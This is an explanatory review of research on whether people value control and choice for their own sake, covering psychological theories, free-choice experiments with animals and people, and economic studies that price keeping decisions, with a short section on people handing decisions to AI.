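# Evidence that people value control and choice for their own sake

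## What it means to value control for its own sake

People often make a decision themselves even when another person or a machine would decide better. Psychologists have written about the pleasure of being in control for more than a century. Economists have since estimated its value in money, and neuroscientists have looked for it in the brain's reward system. Researchers in all three fields want to know whether people value control only for what it brings, or even when it brings nothing. The same question now applies to decisions that people could hand to AI.

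### Choice, control and the right to decide

A choice is a selection among two or more options. Control is the power to affect what happens, and a choice does not always provide it. Someone who picks one of two lottery tickets has made a choice, but the draw is still random. *Choice enhances touch pleasantness*, a study of how people experience touch, makes the same distinction but notes that choice and control usually go together, because people ordinarily bring about good outcomes and prevent bad ones by choosing.

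Perceived control is a person's belief that their actions affect what happens, whether or not that belief is true. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that this belief predicts behaviour better than actual control does. People who wrongly think they have control are motivated to act, and people who wrongly think they have none become helpless. An illusion of control is the belief that one can influence an outcome that chance determines. Locus of control is a person's general belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions (internal) or on outside forces (external).

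A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision, but holding one does not guarantee much control. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to managers who use AI. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while the manager still signs. Human advisers can also acquire it. If a client always signs for one of the three funds on her adviser's shortlist, the adviser has most of the control even though the client holds the decision right.

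### Why someone might pick her own pension fund

Suppose a woman chooses her own pension fund and can expect to retire with $400,000 on average, when an adviser's choice would leave her with an average of $440,000 after fees. The $40,000 difference is her control premium, the expected money a person gives up to make a decision themselves.

The instrumental value of control is what it is worth because of the outcomes it brings. If the woman cares only about the average sum, keeping this decision has an instrumental value of minus $40,000. The intrinsic value of control is what it is worth to her apart from those outcomes. If she knows both figures and has no other reason to keep the decision, the intrinsic value of keeping it must be at least $40,000, or she would hire the adviser.

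She may well have other reasons, though:

- She may distrust the adviser. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a paper on when to delegate to AI, uses financial advisers as an everyday case of agents whose interests differ from their clients', since they charge fees that the clients would rather not pay. Distrust is a belief about outcomes, so a decision kept for this reason has instrumental value in her eyes.
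- She may know her own tastes better than the adviser does. Perhaps she refuses to own tobacco shares, or plans to stop work at 58. The adviser's fund is then better only by a measure that is not hers.
- She may overrate herself. If she believes that her own picks will bring $460,000, she gives up nothing as she sees it.
- She may fear regret, and dread the thought of having handed over her savings just before a crash. This motive also works in reverse. Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010), in *Born to Choose*, a review of research on the need for control, suggest that people sometimes avoid decisions because they expect regret or blame if they choose badly.
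- She may enjoy choosing, and like to spend an evening with fund reports. This comes closest to valuing control itself, but a pretend portfolio might give her the same pleasure while the adviser looked after the real money.
- She may be curious. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* lists curiosity among the rival explanations for choice-seeking, along with the wish to explore options now in order to exploit them later.

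Her attitude to risk could also fully explain her choice. Suppose the adviser's fund pays more on average but swings more than hers. Economists compare such gambles by their certainty equivalents, the sure sums that a person finds as good as the gambles themselves. If she is cautious, she might value her own fund at a sure $390,000 and the adviser's at a sure $385,000. She would then keep the decision even if she cared nothing for control, so the $40,000 is not evidence that she values control for its own sake.

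A good experiment has to rule these motives out. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, built theirs around an equation that holds when a person is exactly indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it:

certainty equivalent of the gamble if I decide + intrinsic value of deciding = certainty equivalent of the gamble if the other person decides

The experimenters first found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Later, the same participants priced the two resulting gambles with no mention of who would decide. Because each participant priced both gambles, their attitude to risk affected both prices. On average, they priced the gambles that came from delegating 16.7 percent higher, so something other than the money had made keeping the decision equally attractive. Overconfidence needs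 a separate check, so *The intrinsic value of choice* asked participants how accurate they believed their own choices to be.

Intrinsic value measured in this way is the value left over after a study accounts for other explanations. It could include the pleasure of choosing or the fear of regret as well as a liking for control, since all three depend on someone making a decision. A design that removes the effects of distrust and overconfidence may still leave pleasure and regret in the measure.

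### Theories that predict an intrinsic value

Philosophers wrote about this first. Bartling and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who counted liberty among the elements of well-being, and Martha Nussbaum, who holds that people's central capabilities have value in themselves and not only as means to further pursuits. These claims concern what is good for people. Whether people actually want control for its own sake is a question for psychology, where four proposals give reasons to expect that they do.

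The oldest of the four was a reply to drive theory, which held that animals and people act to relieve bodily needs such as hunger. Drive theory could not easily explain play and curiosity, which relieve no obvious need. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed an additional inborn motive called effectance, a tendency to try to affect one's surroundings when no bodily need is pressing. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of behaviour connected simply to the "pleasure of being a cause". Effectance would explain why the woman likes making things happen, but not why she would value decision rights in particular, since she could satisfy the motive by gardening and leave the pension to the adviser.

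Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, from the 1960s, bears more directly on decisions. Reactance is the unpleasant state people feel when something threatens or removes a freedom they believed they had. It drives them to restore that freedom, and, as *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* explains, they may resist even when resisting does not bring them the best outcome. On this theory, how someone gives up control matters, so the woman might happily hire an adviser but fight an employer who assigned her the same one. Reactance gives much less reason to expect that people will pay for control they never thought they had.

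Writers on this subject probably cite Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory most readily, but it gives less support than it seems to for the claim that people value control for its own sake. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) argue that people have inborn needs for competence, close relationships and autonomy, and that their well-being suffers if any of the three goes unmet. Bartling and colleagues, who use the theory to explain why decision rights might have intrinsic value, describe autonomy as the absence of being controlled. Deci and Ryan mean volition, the experience of acting in accord with one's own integrated sense of self, and they object to equating it with independence or an internal locus of control. In their sense, a woman who gladly hands her pension to an adviser keeps her autonomy, though she may lose it if she does so under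 pressure from her family. They regard an unusually strong desire to be in control of a situation as a sign that a person's needs have gone unmet, much as an unusually strong desire for food suggests past hunger.

Leotti and colleagues make the boldest claim of the four, that the need for control is biological and that evolution selected it because it helps animals survive. They compare choosing with eating. They cite findings that animals and people prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that does not, even when the expected reward is the same. They also cite strong stress responses in rodents that are physically restrained but not injured. In another experiment they cite, four-month-old infants learned that their own actions produced a reward, and they became upset when the experimenters broke the connection, even if the rewards kept coming.

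Restraint takes away movement and escape as well as choice, so the rodents' stress is weak evidence about decisions. The evidence from infants is better because they lost control but kept the reward. Leotti and colleagues still listed as an open question whether exercising choice is rewarding independent of its consequences. They also separate wanting to have choices from wanting to make them, and the claim that people are born wanting to have choices does not imply that they also want to make them.

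If the biological account is right, control has value both as a means and for its own sake. Evolution would have favoured the desire for control because control brought food and safety, but a person can have that desire without thinking of either, just as people like sweet things without calculating the calories.

### The rival idea that choosing has usually paid off

A simpler explanation is that people learn to like choice because choosing normally helps. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* notes that choosing lets a person take the better of two options and reduces uncertainty about what will follow. Ly and colleagues describe how people could come to like choice this way. When an outcome is better than expected, dopamine signals in the brain register the difference, called a prediction error, and strengthen the tendency to repeat whatever led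 to the outcome. That includes both the option chosen and the act of choosing. They cite modelling work in which these signals were larger when people had a choice than when they had none. After enough good outcomes, the mere prospect of a choice becomes attractive, and it may stay attractive even when choosing improves nothing.

The two accounts can both be true, and Leotti and colleagues include reinforcement of the decision process in their explanation of how control comes to feel good. But the accounts lead to different predictions. A learned liking for control should depend on a person's history, so it should be weaker in someone whose choices have turned out badly and fade when choosing stops bringing good results. An inborn liking should appear early and persist. The infant experiment cannot distinguish between them, because the infants had first learned that their actions worked.

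A learned liking for control still counts as intrinsic value under the definition above, since the person would give something up for control that brings no other benefit. But if the woman with the pension found out that she likes to choose because her choices used to serve her well, she could reasonably ask whether that liking deserves any weight in a decision the adviser would make better.

### What people ask for, what they do and what they would endorse

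That possibility is a reason to distinguish between several attitudes that one person can hold towards the same decision. The woman may ask the adviser to take over everything, but her behaviour may reveal a different attitude if she logs in every month and moves the money back. Her reflective attitude is the view she would hold after learning the costs, trying the alternatives and thinking it over, for instance after ten years of statements and a trial year with the adviser in charge. She might then decide that she was wrong to ask the adviser to take over, or that she was wrong to keep moving the money back.

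Experiments mostly record what people do and surveys mostly record what they say, so reflective attitudes are harder to observe. Later regret is one of the few signs of them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found such regret in a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements not truly their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for these effects. Yet some people who sent messages the AI had drafted later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

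So people can ask for something, approve of it at the time and reject it later. The study does not establish how often that happens, and some of the regret may have come from how recipients reacted to the messages rather than from having let an AI write them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they do not treat deference as harmful in itself.

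The distinction matters for AI because people can ask a system that faithfully does what they ask to take over their decisions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that many such handovers could add up to "gradual disempowerment" without any AI seizing power. They argued that as AI systems outcompete people for roles in the economy, culture and other systems that society depends on, people lose the ability to steer those systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that each handover could be reasonable while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that the convincing versions of the story need either AI that fails to serve human interests or power concentrated in a few human hands, and that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI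 could be "a grave mistake". In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, an online discussion, a commenter writing on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues argues, though not with certainty, that even fully aligned personal AIs might fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race. The test used in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is whether decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. If people value control for its own sake, an AI could pass that test on every decision and still leave them without the control they wanted.

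## Experiments where choosing does not change the outcome

To test whether people value choosing for its own sake, an experimenter can make the outcome the same whether or not they choose. Participants pick between a route that leads to a further choice and a route that leads straight to a single option, and both routes have the same payoff. In the pension example, every fund, including the adviser's pick, would be certain to leave the woman with $440,000. Someone who cares only about the payoff has no reason to favour either route, so a consistent preference for the route with the choice, which researchers call a free-choice preference, needs another explanation.

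### Rats, pigeons and monkeys

Voss and Homzie ran an early experiment of this kind with rats in 1970. One path in their maze led directly to food, and another led to a fork whose branches all reached the same food. In *The lure of choice*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the animal work, Bown (2006) gives the result as 59 to 41 in favour of the path with the fork.

Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, gave pigeons two white keys, and pecking either one occasionally opened a second stage. One white key led to two lit keys, and a peck on either produced food after a fixed wait. The other led to only one lit key, with the same wait. The birds pecked more on the white key that led to a choice. By Bown's count, when a pigeon changed its pattern of pecking, it moved towards free choice 44 times out of 45.

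Two lit keys are also brighter, more varied and easier to hit than one, so pigeons might prefer them for reasons other than choice. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, controlled for the first two differences by lighting four keys on each side. Only green keys gave food. The free side had three green keys and one red, the forced side had one green and three red, and the birds still preferred the free side. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, varied the size of the keys. Pigeons reliably preferred two medium keys to one large key, so a bigger target alone doesn't explain the preference. But they usually preferred one medium key to two small ones, even though it gave them no choice.

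Animals can prefer having an extra option even when they hardly ever use it. Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005), in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*, compare this to a diner who always orders seafood but slightly prefers a restaurant that also serves meat. Their pigeons chose between two pairs of keys. Both pairs included a green key that produced food after 20 seconds. The second key was either yellow, which produced food after 40 seconds, or red, which never did. With both pairs, the birds pecked green almost exclusively and got all their food from it, but they still tended to prefer the pair with yellow.

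The preference was small and fragile. Catania, de Souza and Ono compare it to what might occur if one key produced 52.5 rewards an hour and the other 47.5, a difference of about a tenth. They report data from five birds, two of which became too erratic to finish the full sequence, and leave out two more from pilot versions. *Choosing to choose* (Goldsmith, 2013), a thesis on hens, replicated the original pigeon result once, but two further experiments did not find as strong an effect. One of these tried to equalise how often the hens entered each second stage.

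Monkeys' preference for having a choice depends on how good the extra options are. Bown describes work by Suzuki in which monkeys could take a single option or a set of three. They preferred the set when two of its options matched the single one and the third was worse, but not when two of the three were worse. Suzuki also found that people were more likely to take the route that offered a choice when every option on it was at least as good as the single one. This could reflect ordinary caution, since an animal that sometimes picks carelessly is more likely to get a bad option from a set that contains more of them.

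These experiments don't settle whether animals learn to like choice or are born liking it. Catania and Sagvolden allow for both. Catania, de Souza and Ono see a problem with the learning explanation, because the pigeons' preference does not reliably grow with the number of options. If the birds had learned that more options mean better odds, three keys should attract them more than two.

### The lure of choice in people

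In most of these experiments, the animal got the same food whichever route it took, so preferring choice did not leave it worse off. In *The lure of choice*, Bown, Read and Summers (2002) asked whether choice could also change what people end up with. In two of their studies, participants decided between a single item and a pair of items from which they would then pick one. An item attracted more people when it was part of a pair than when it was offered alone.

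The third study by Bown and colleagues used a version of the Monty Hall problem with four doors instead of the usual three. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch to one of the two remaining doors. Under the usual rules, the first door wins one time in four and each of the other two wins three times in eight, so switching is better. To switch, some participants had to name their new door straight away. Others could first say that they wanted to choose between the two doors, and name one afterwards. More people switched when they could put off naming a door, although the odds were the same. In this study the lure of choice helped participants, because switching improved their odds.

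The chance to choose can also draw people away from what they would otherwise prefer. Bown, whose thesis covers ten experiments with 2,426 participants, calls the effect "moderate but robust". In several experiments, Bown paired an inferior item with one of two good options and varied which one. In one scenario, some participants saw the inferior item alongside a nightclub named Diesel and others saw it alongside a rival named Cherish, so Bown could separate the effect of the pairing from the popularity of either club. Bown also cites work by Szrek and Baron, in which people were more likely to buy an insurance policy when they could pick it over a worse one than when it was the only one on offer.

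These studies show that people move towards choice, but provide little evidence of why. Bown considers that people may want to postpone a commitment, keep their options open, prolong the fun or determine things for themselves. Only the last of these resembles a liking for control. Bown prefers to explain the behaviour as a rule of thumb. In nature, more options usually mean a better result, so people (and other animals) seek options without working out whether they will help, and marketers take advantage of this.

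### Fifty choices and fifty computer picks

Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, tested whether people like the act of choosing or only follow such a rule. Students in Israel saw two closed boxes on a screen, clicked on one and saw how many points it held, but never saw what the other held. They did this 50 times choosing freely and 50 times with the computer marking the box they had to open, in either order, so both blocks took the same number of clicks. The participants believed that the points were worth money, but the sequence of points was fixed in advance and everyone received the same small payment.

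After each block the students estimated their points and rated how much they had enjoyed it and how much control they had felt. Then they said whether they wanted to choose or let the computer choose in a third part, which never took place. In the first experiment, 81 percent of the 107 participants wanted to choose. In a repeat with 56 participants, 88 percent did, for a combined total of about 83 percent.

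In the first experiment, students rated their enjoyment at 6.5 out of 9 when they chose and 5.0 when the computer chose. Their estimates of the points they had won were nearly equal, at 106 and 102. Students who enjoyed choosing more than having the computer choose were more likely to ask to choose again, while the difference in estimated points did not predict what they asked for. This fits an earlier finding by Leotti and Delgado that people liked a cue announcing a choice better than a cue announcing no choice, even though both led to the same money. But enjoyment explained only about 16 percent of the variation in what people asked for. Shoval and colleagues measured enjoyment without manipulating it, and they accept that they cannot firmly say it caused the preference.

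Another of their experiments suggests that the 83 percent includes many people who hardly cared. On every trial, 44 students decided whether to pick a box themselves or leave it to the computer. They picked for themselves 78 percent of the time on average, though individuals ranged from 30 to 100 percent. When asked about a further round, they could also answer that they did not mind who chose. Only 23, about half, wanted to choose, while 17 did not mind and 4 wanted the computer to choose. Still, the 17 who did not mind had picked for themselves on 69 percent of trials.

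The remaining experiments changed one feature of the task at a time:

| What participants did before answering | Participants | Wanted to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Both blocks, first experiment | 107 | 81% |
| Both blocks, repeat | 56 | 88% |
| Read the instructions and imagined both blocks | 254 | 72% |
| Both blocks while doing a memory task | 80 | 66% |
| The same, but told to choose as randomly as possible | 38 | 45% |
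| Both blocks, where the boxes held sums to check instead of points | 21 | 52% |

In the memory task, participants had to remember how many points they had won on the previous trial. Half of the 80 might have asked for the computer's help just to make the next round easier, so Shoval and colleagues told some of them that the task would continue and others that it would stop. The two groups gave similar answers, 68 and 64 percent.

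In the last two rows, participants had no preference for choosing when they had to choose at random or when it made no difference to them what the box held. Shoval and colleagues conclude that picking something is rewarding only when people are acting on a preference of their own. However, the experiment with sums had only 21 participants, so it could have missed a modest preference.

### Habit, boredom, curiosity and politeness

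When rewards are equal, choosing brings no real benefit, but people may still prefer it out of a habit formed when choosing did bring better results. Shoval and colleagues argue that habit is not the whole explanation. If years of good results had taught people to prefer choice, they reason, the preference should be fully formed before the task begins, and another 50 choices should hardly affect it. But the preference was stronger among people who had done the task. After the researchers excluded participants who doubted that the imagined task would go ahead, it was 83 percent among those who had done the task and 73 percent among those who had not. Participants with the memory task also wanted choice less, although a habit should need little attention and distracted people might be expected to rely on it more.

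The argument counts against a fixed rule of "choose when you can", but the same results still leave a large role for habit. Of the people who only imagined the task, 73 percent wanted to choose, compared with 83 percent of those who had done it. Measured from an even split, more than two-thirds of the preference for choosing was therefore present in people who had never opened a box. The ten-point difference is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing separate experiments. Most of those who imagined the task took part online, for a chance at a prize of about $75. In the one version run in a laboratory, 76 percent wanted to choose, which narrows the difference to about seven points.

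People might also feel a learned liking only when they encounter the thing itself. People who have learned to like coffee may want it more when they smell it than when they read the word on a menu, but this does not mean that their liking was not learned. The imagination result suggests that choosing feels good while people do it, but does not show whether this is because choosing has served them well before.

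Boredom is harder to rule out as an explanation than Shoval and colleagues suggest. Students picked boxes about as often when they could hand the choice to the computer by pressing a button as when they had to sit and wait, so they were not choosing merely to have something to do. But opening 50 boxes on the computer's orders is dull even with the clicking. Shoval and colleagues believe that the memory task dampened the pleasure of choosing, but among people rating their first block, enjoyment of choosing was 6.6 in the first experiment and 7.5 with the memory task. Enjoyment of the computer's picks rose more, from 5.2 to 7.0. The memory task seems to have made the block without choice more interesting, as one would expect if choosing had relieved boredom. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different groups of students.

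Curiosity probably explains less of the preference for choosing. Participants saw inside one box per trial in both blocks, so choosing gave them no extra information, although they may have hoped to discover a pattern. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, Munuera and colleagues found that people still opted to choose for themselves about two-thirds of the time when they had already learned which options were certain to pay.

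Some participants may have given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted. This explanation cannot account for the difference in enjoyment in the first block, because nobody had yet heard that there would be another condition. It also fits poorly with the random-choice and arithmetic experiments, where participants showed no preference when asked the same closing question. But it may explain the ratings of control. In the first block of the first experiment, people who chose reported hardly more control than people who followed the computer (4.8 against 4.4). A clear gap appeared only in the second block, when participants could compare the two conditions, and Shoval and colleagues suspect that they were then answering according to what they thought the study was about.

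Participants enjoyed choosing even though they didn't feel much more in control and had no control over their points. They may have been enjoying the activity of deciding rather than control for its own sake. If so, the woman with the pension could get the same enjoyment from her pretend portfolio.

Another possibility is that participants hoped to win more by choosing, much as people in Ellen Langer's experiments valued lottery tickets more when they had picked them themselves. This would explain why the preference disappeared when there were no points to win. The nearly equal estimates of points are only weak evidence against this explanation. They varied so widely from person to person that a small imagined advantage could easily have gone unnoticed, and an estimate of past winnings does not measure hope for the next box. Shoval and colleagues suggest instead that choosing makes people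 more engaged and so intensifies whatever they already feel. If so, people should be less keen to choose when all the options are bad, but the researchers did not test this.

Nobody in these experiments had to give up money to choose. The 83 percent who preferred choosing could include both people who would give up the choice for a penny and people who would refuse a hundred dollars for it. If the woman with the pension resembled these students, she would probably pick her own fund when the adviser's fund paid the same. The experiments don't show whether she would still do so if it cost her $40,000.

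## Experiments that put a price on keeping a decision

Economists have designed games to measure the control premium, in which participants can expect to earn less by keeping a decision than by handing it over.

### Keeping decisions that it would pay to hand over

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening knew of no earlier evidence that people would pay for power or autonomy, so they tested for it with a two-player card game in Zurich, reported in *The Lure of Authority* (2013). The principal starts with the decision right, and the agent can only recommend a card. One of the 36 cards lies face up and pays each player 10 points. Among the face-down cards, one is the principal's favourite and pays her 40 points, another is the agent's favourite and pays him 40, and the other 33 pay nothing. Each player buys a chance of seeing every card, and a better chance costs more. Then the player with the decision right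 picks a card for both.

Before the search begins, the principal can give the agent the right to decide. She can then no longer insist on her favourite card, but the agent searches harder because nobody can overrule him. In two of the four versions of the game, the agent's favourite card also paid the principal 35 points, so she could expect to earn more by giving up the right. Principals did so in only about 40 percent of these cases. Their own forecasts of how hard agents would search implied that giving up the right would earn them more in a clear majority of cases, so they were not simply afraid that the agent would be lazy.

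Fehr and colleagues think that principals disliked having an agent overrule them. Some principals saw all the cards after handing over the right to choose, and then had to accept the agent's favourite instead of their own. They were less likely to hand over the right again in the next round than principals who had seen nothing, although the agent's card paid both groups the same. Fear of regret could also explain this, since a principal who has seen her favourite card knows what she would have earned by keeping the right.

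The game shows that a principal who says no prefers to keep the decision at that particular cost, but not how much more she would have paid. She may also have refused out of caution, or because she dislikes not knowing what the agent will do. In theory, she gave up little by refusing, since she could expect 23.3 points if she kept the right and 24.0 or 25.6 if she gave it up, though the 0.7-point difference turned out to be much larger in practice.

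### Finding the point of indifference

Fehr and Herz then worked with Björn Bartling on a game to put a price on keeping a decision. The principal and the agent each choose one of two projects and an effort level of up to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. Whoever ends up with the decision right carries out their own plan and bears the cost of the effort.

The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, rather than answering yes or no. If the agent has chosen at least that much effort, he makes the decision, and otherwise she does. If she sets the minimum too low, she may hand the decision to an agent whose effort leaves her worse off, and if she sets it too high, she may keep a decision she would rather have given away. Her best answer is therefore the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over,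 whatever she expects the agent to do.

That answer determines two gambles. She faces the first if she keeps the decision, with her own project, effort and costs. She faces the second if the agent makes just enough effort to get the decision and picks the project he prefers. In the second part of the experiment, she names the smallest sure sum she would accept in place of each gamble. The computer then draws a sum at random. She receives it if it is at least as large as hers and otherwise plays the gamble, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. Each gamble also pays another participant what the agent would have earned, so any generosity towards agents affects both of the sums she names.

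In one of the ten games, the principal earns 220 points if her own project succeeds, 190 if the agent's project does, and 100 after a failure. Suppose she plans an effort of 60 on her own project, which costs 36 points. If she keeps the decision, she has a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64, an average of 136. If she cared only about average points, she would let the agent decide whenever the agent's effort was 40 or more, because a 40 percent chance of 190 and a 60 percent chance of 100 also average 136.

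But suppose she demands an effort of 55. Later, she prices the gamble from keeping the decision at 120 points and the gamble from handing it over at 140. She was indifferent between them when the first one came with the right to decide, so that right must make up the difference:

120 (certainty equivalent if I decide) + 20 (intrinsic value of deciding) = 140 (certainty equivalent if the agent decides)

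Her gap is 16.7 percent of 120, the same as the average Bartling and colleagues found. They found a gap in all ten games, and people who valued deciding highly in one game tended to do so in the others, which suggests a fairly stable taste. The value of deciding rose with the stakes, so it was not a fixed sum per decision. It also rose when the principal and the agent had more similar interests. If it came from distrust, it should have fallen, because a principal has less to fear from an agent who wants nearly the same thing.

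Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 principals. The average gap was 17.0 percent, almost identical to the 16.7 percent in the original as published in 2014. Among 30 pairs of people who acted jointly as principals, the average was 17.6 percent. The gap was 8.6 percent in the 21 pairs where both members were content with how they reached decisions, and 38.7 percent in the other nine, where someone felt excluded or gave up. In the version published in 2023, Buffat and colleagues call this comparison exploratory.

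Members of these pairs may have answered carelessly, since they more often confirmed an answer before discussing it. That seems more plausible than people who work badly together having a special love of control. Carelessness could then account for some of the ordinary gap too. For example, a principal might demand from the agent the same effort she planned to make herself, which in the game above would mean a minimum of 60. Handing over the decision would then give her a gamble averaging 154 points, compared with 136 for keeping it, and she would seem to value the decision right at about 18 points.

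This shortcut would also produce larger gaps at higher stakes and with more similar interests, as Bartling and colleagues found. It probably can't explain everything, because in four of the ten games it gives the right minimum for someone who cares only about average points, and participants still showed a gap in those games. However, a cautious person could show a gap even there, because the payoffs from handing over the decision vary less.

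In the earlier games, principals started with the decision right, so part of what they gave up to keep it may reflect ordinary reluctance to lose something they already had. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, had participants buy the right instead. She first found the odds at which each person liked two gambles equally well, then asked what they would pay to choose between them rather than leave the choice to chance or another person. On average people paid something, and they paid more when the stakes and the risk were higher. But if someone's stated odds were slightly off, they would prefer one gamble, and the right to choose would have some instrumental value.

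### Betting on one's own answers

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to compare people's choices with their beliefs. Participants looked at each of their own logic questions and each of an anonymous partner's for 15 seconds, and estimated the chance that it would be answered correctly. They then chose between pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet paid $20 if they later answered one of their own questions correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. Since both bets paid $20 or nothing, participants' attitude to risk did not matter.

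If participants had always bet on whoever they thought more likely to be right, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time. They did so 64.9 percent of the time, and the average person gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected winnings.

The gap between those two percentages may be too large. In their 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues reported a smaller gap for the 86 participants who had stated their beliefs. These participants bet on themselves 59.9 percent of the time, while their beliefs implied 56.3 percent. The figure of 64.9 percent came from 22 other participants, who looked at the questions while they bet and never estimated any chances. If the published 64.9 percent has the same origin, the published gap compares one group's bets with another group's beliefs.

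The premium also varied widely from person to person. Of the 84 participants whose individual choices Owens and colleagues analysed, 69 behaved as if they would bet on themselves until their partner's chances were better by a fixed margin. The researchers could tell only roughly how large each person's margin was. They first assumed it was in the middle of the possible range, which gave an average premium of $1.19 on expected winnings of about $8. When they instead assumed a margin of zero for everyone who had never turned down the better bet, the average fell to 62 cents.

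On the second count, 45 people paid nothing, 18 gave up about $3 each to rely on themselves, and 6 gave up money to rely on their partner. Most of those 45 still preferred to rely on themselves when the two chances were equal, like the students who wanted to open their own boxes when it cost them nothing.

People might also bet on themselves because they know less about their partner and dislike the uncertainty. To test this, Owens and colleagues told one group how well the partner had done on an earlier quiz, how many people had answered each question correctly and how confident the partner was. Overall, this group bet on themselves 59.7 percent of the time, close to the 59.3 percent their beliefs implied. But the average individual premium was higher than in the groups with less information. Much of this mismatch comes from a few people who repeatedly bet on their partner even though it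 lowered their expected earnings. The group had only 26 people, so the test is weak evidence either way.

The stated beliefs may also be biased. Participants earned money for accurate estimates through a procedure that in effect let them swap a bet on an answer for a lottery with known odds. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, warn that a liking for control can distort such procedures, since people may prefer a bet on their own ability to an equally good random one. Someone with that preference would overstate her chances to keep the bet. Her later bets on herself would then look more reasonable than they were, so Owens and colleagues believe they have probably underestimated the premium.

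Participants in this experiment made every bet themselves, and each bet determined whose skill their pay would depend on. They may therefore have been paying to rely on themselves more than to keep the right to decide.

### Paying to keep a decision from an algorithm

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot (2017) replaced the other person with a computer. Their 50 participants first picked one of two coloured shapes in each of 120 trials. In half the trials the better shape won them £10, and in the other half it saved them from losing £10. The participants tried to work out what made some shapes better, but the outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time.

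In another 120 trials, participants could pick a shape themselves or let an algorithm pick. Each trial offered a different algorithm and showed its success rate and its fee, which ranged from £0 to £10. Participants did not learn the outcomes in this part, so picking a shape could not satisfy any curiosity about the rule.

The algorithm was the better choice in half of the trials, but participants used it in only 28.6 percent of the trials with gains and 29.3 percent of those with losses. They picked for themselves in nearly half of the trials where the algorithm was better, but used the algorithm in only about 5 percent of the trials where picking for themselves was better, a larger imbalance than random errors would have produced.

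The researchers then estimated how good an algorithm had to be before a participant was equally likely to use it or not. For gains, it had to offer an expected £8.15 on average, although participants could expect only £5 from their own picks. Some of the difference came from overconfidence, since participants thought they had picked correctly 57 percent of the time. After subtracting what each person expected from their own picks, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues put the control premium at £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

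The estimate for losses is shaky. The algorithms on offer were worth between minus £10 and zero, but individuals' estimated points of indifference had an average of minus £0.82 and a standard deviation of £7.23. That is too much variation to fit within a £10 range, so some of the estimates must lie outside what people were offered. The delegation rates do not have this problem, and they were almost the same for gains and losses.

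The paper also describes the fee inconsistently. Under the stated rules, participants paid it only if the algorithm picked correctly, so an algorithm with a 90 percent success rate and a £5 fee would be worth 90 percent of the £5 left after the fee, or £4.50. But the paper's worked example subtracts the fee in every case and arrives at £4.

The mistake is probably in the example. The algorithms' average success rate was 71.8 percent, and their average fee was £3.44. If participants always paid the fee, the average algorithm would be worth £3.74 in the trials with gains, but the paper reports £5, which the stated rule could produce. Some participants may also have misunderstood the fee, but this could hardly explain the premium. An algorithm worth about £8 must be right most of the time and have a very low fee, so the misunderstanding would change its apparent value by only about ten pence.

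Participants were dealing with an algorithm, so they had no person to distrust or compete with for power. But some may have disliked algorithms, and the experiment had no human adviser for comparison. Some may also have resented paying a fee, though some of the algorithms were free.

### Whether people know what they are paying

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues go further and argue that participants knew they were losing money and kept control anyway. They asked participants to estimate how accurately they had decided when to use the algorithm, and the average estimate did not differ significantly from the true figure of about 74 percent. Participants who gave higher estimates also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains.

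This is weak evidence that they knew. With correlations of that size, people's real accuracy explained only about 14 and 7 percent of the variation in what they believed. Perceived accuracy at delegating was more closely related to how well people thought they had picked shapes (0.49), so the answers may partly reflect general confidence. Even someone who correctly says that she got a quarter of the decisions wrong may not know that she erred mostly by refusing help. She may see those decisions as mistakes she would like to correct, not as losses she was happy to accept to keep control.

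The quiz experiment provides better evidence because participants could see what they were giving up. When they placed their bets, the screen showed the chances they had estimated. Of the 83 people who had the opportunity, 26 bet on themselves at least once when their own estimate favoured the partner. Some may have clicked carelessly, since 15 people at least once bet on the partner when their own estimate favoured themselves.

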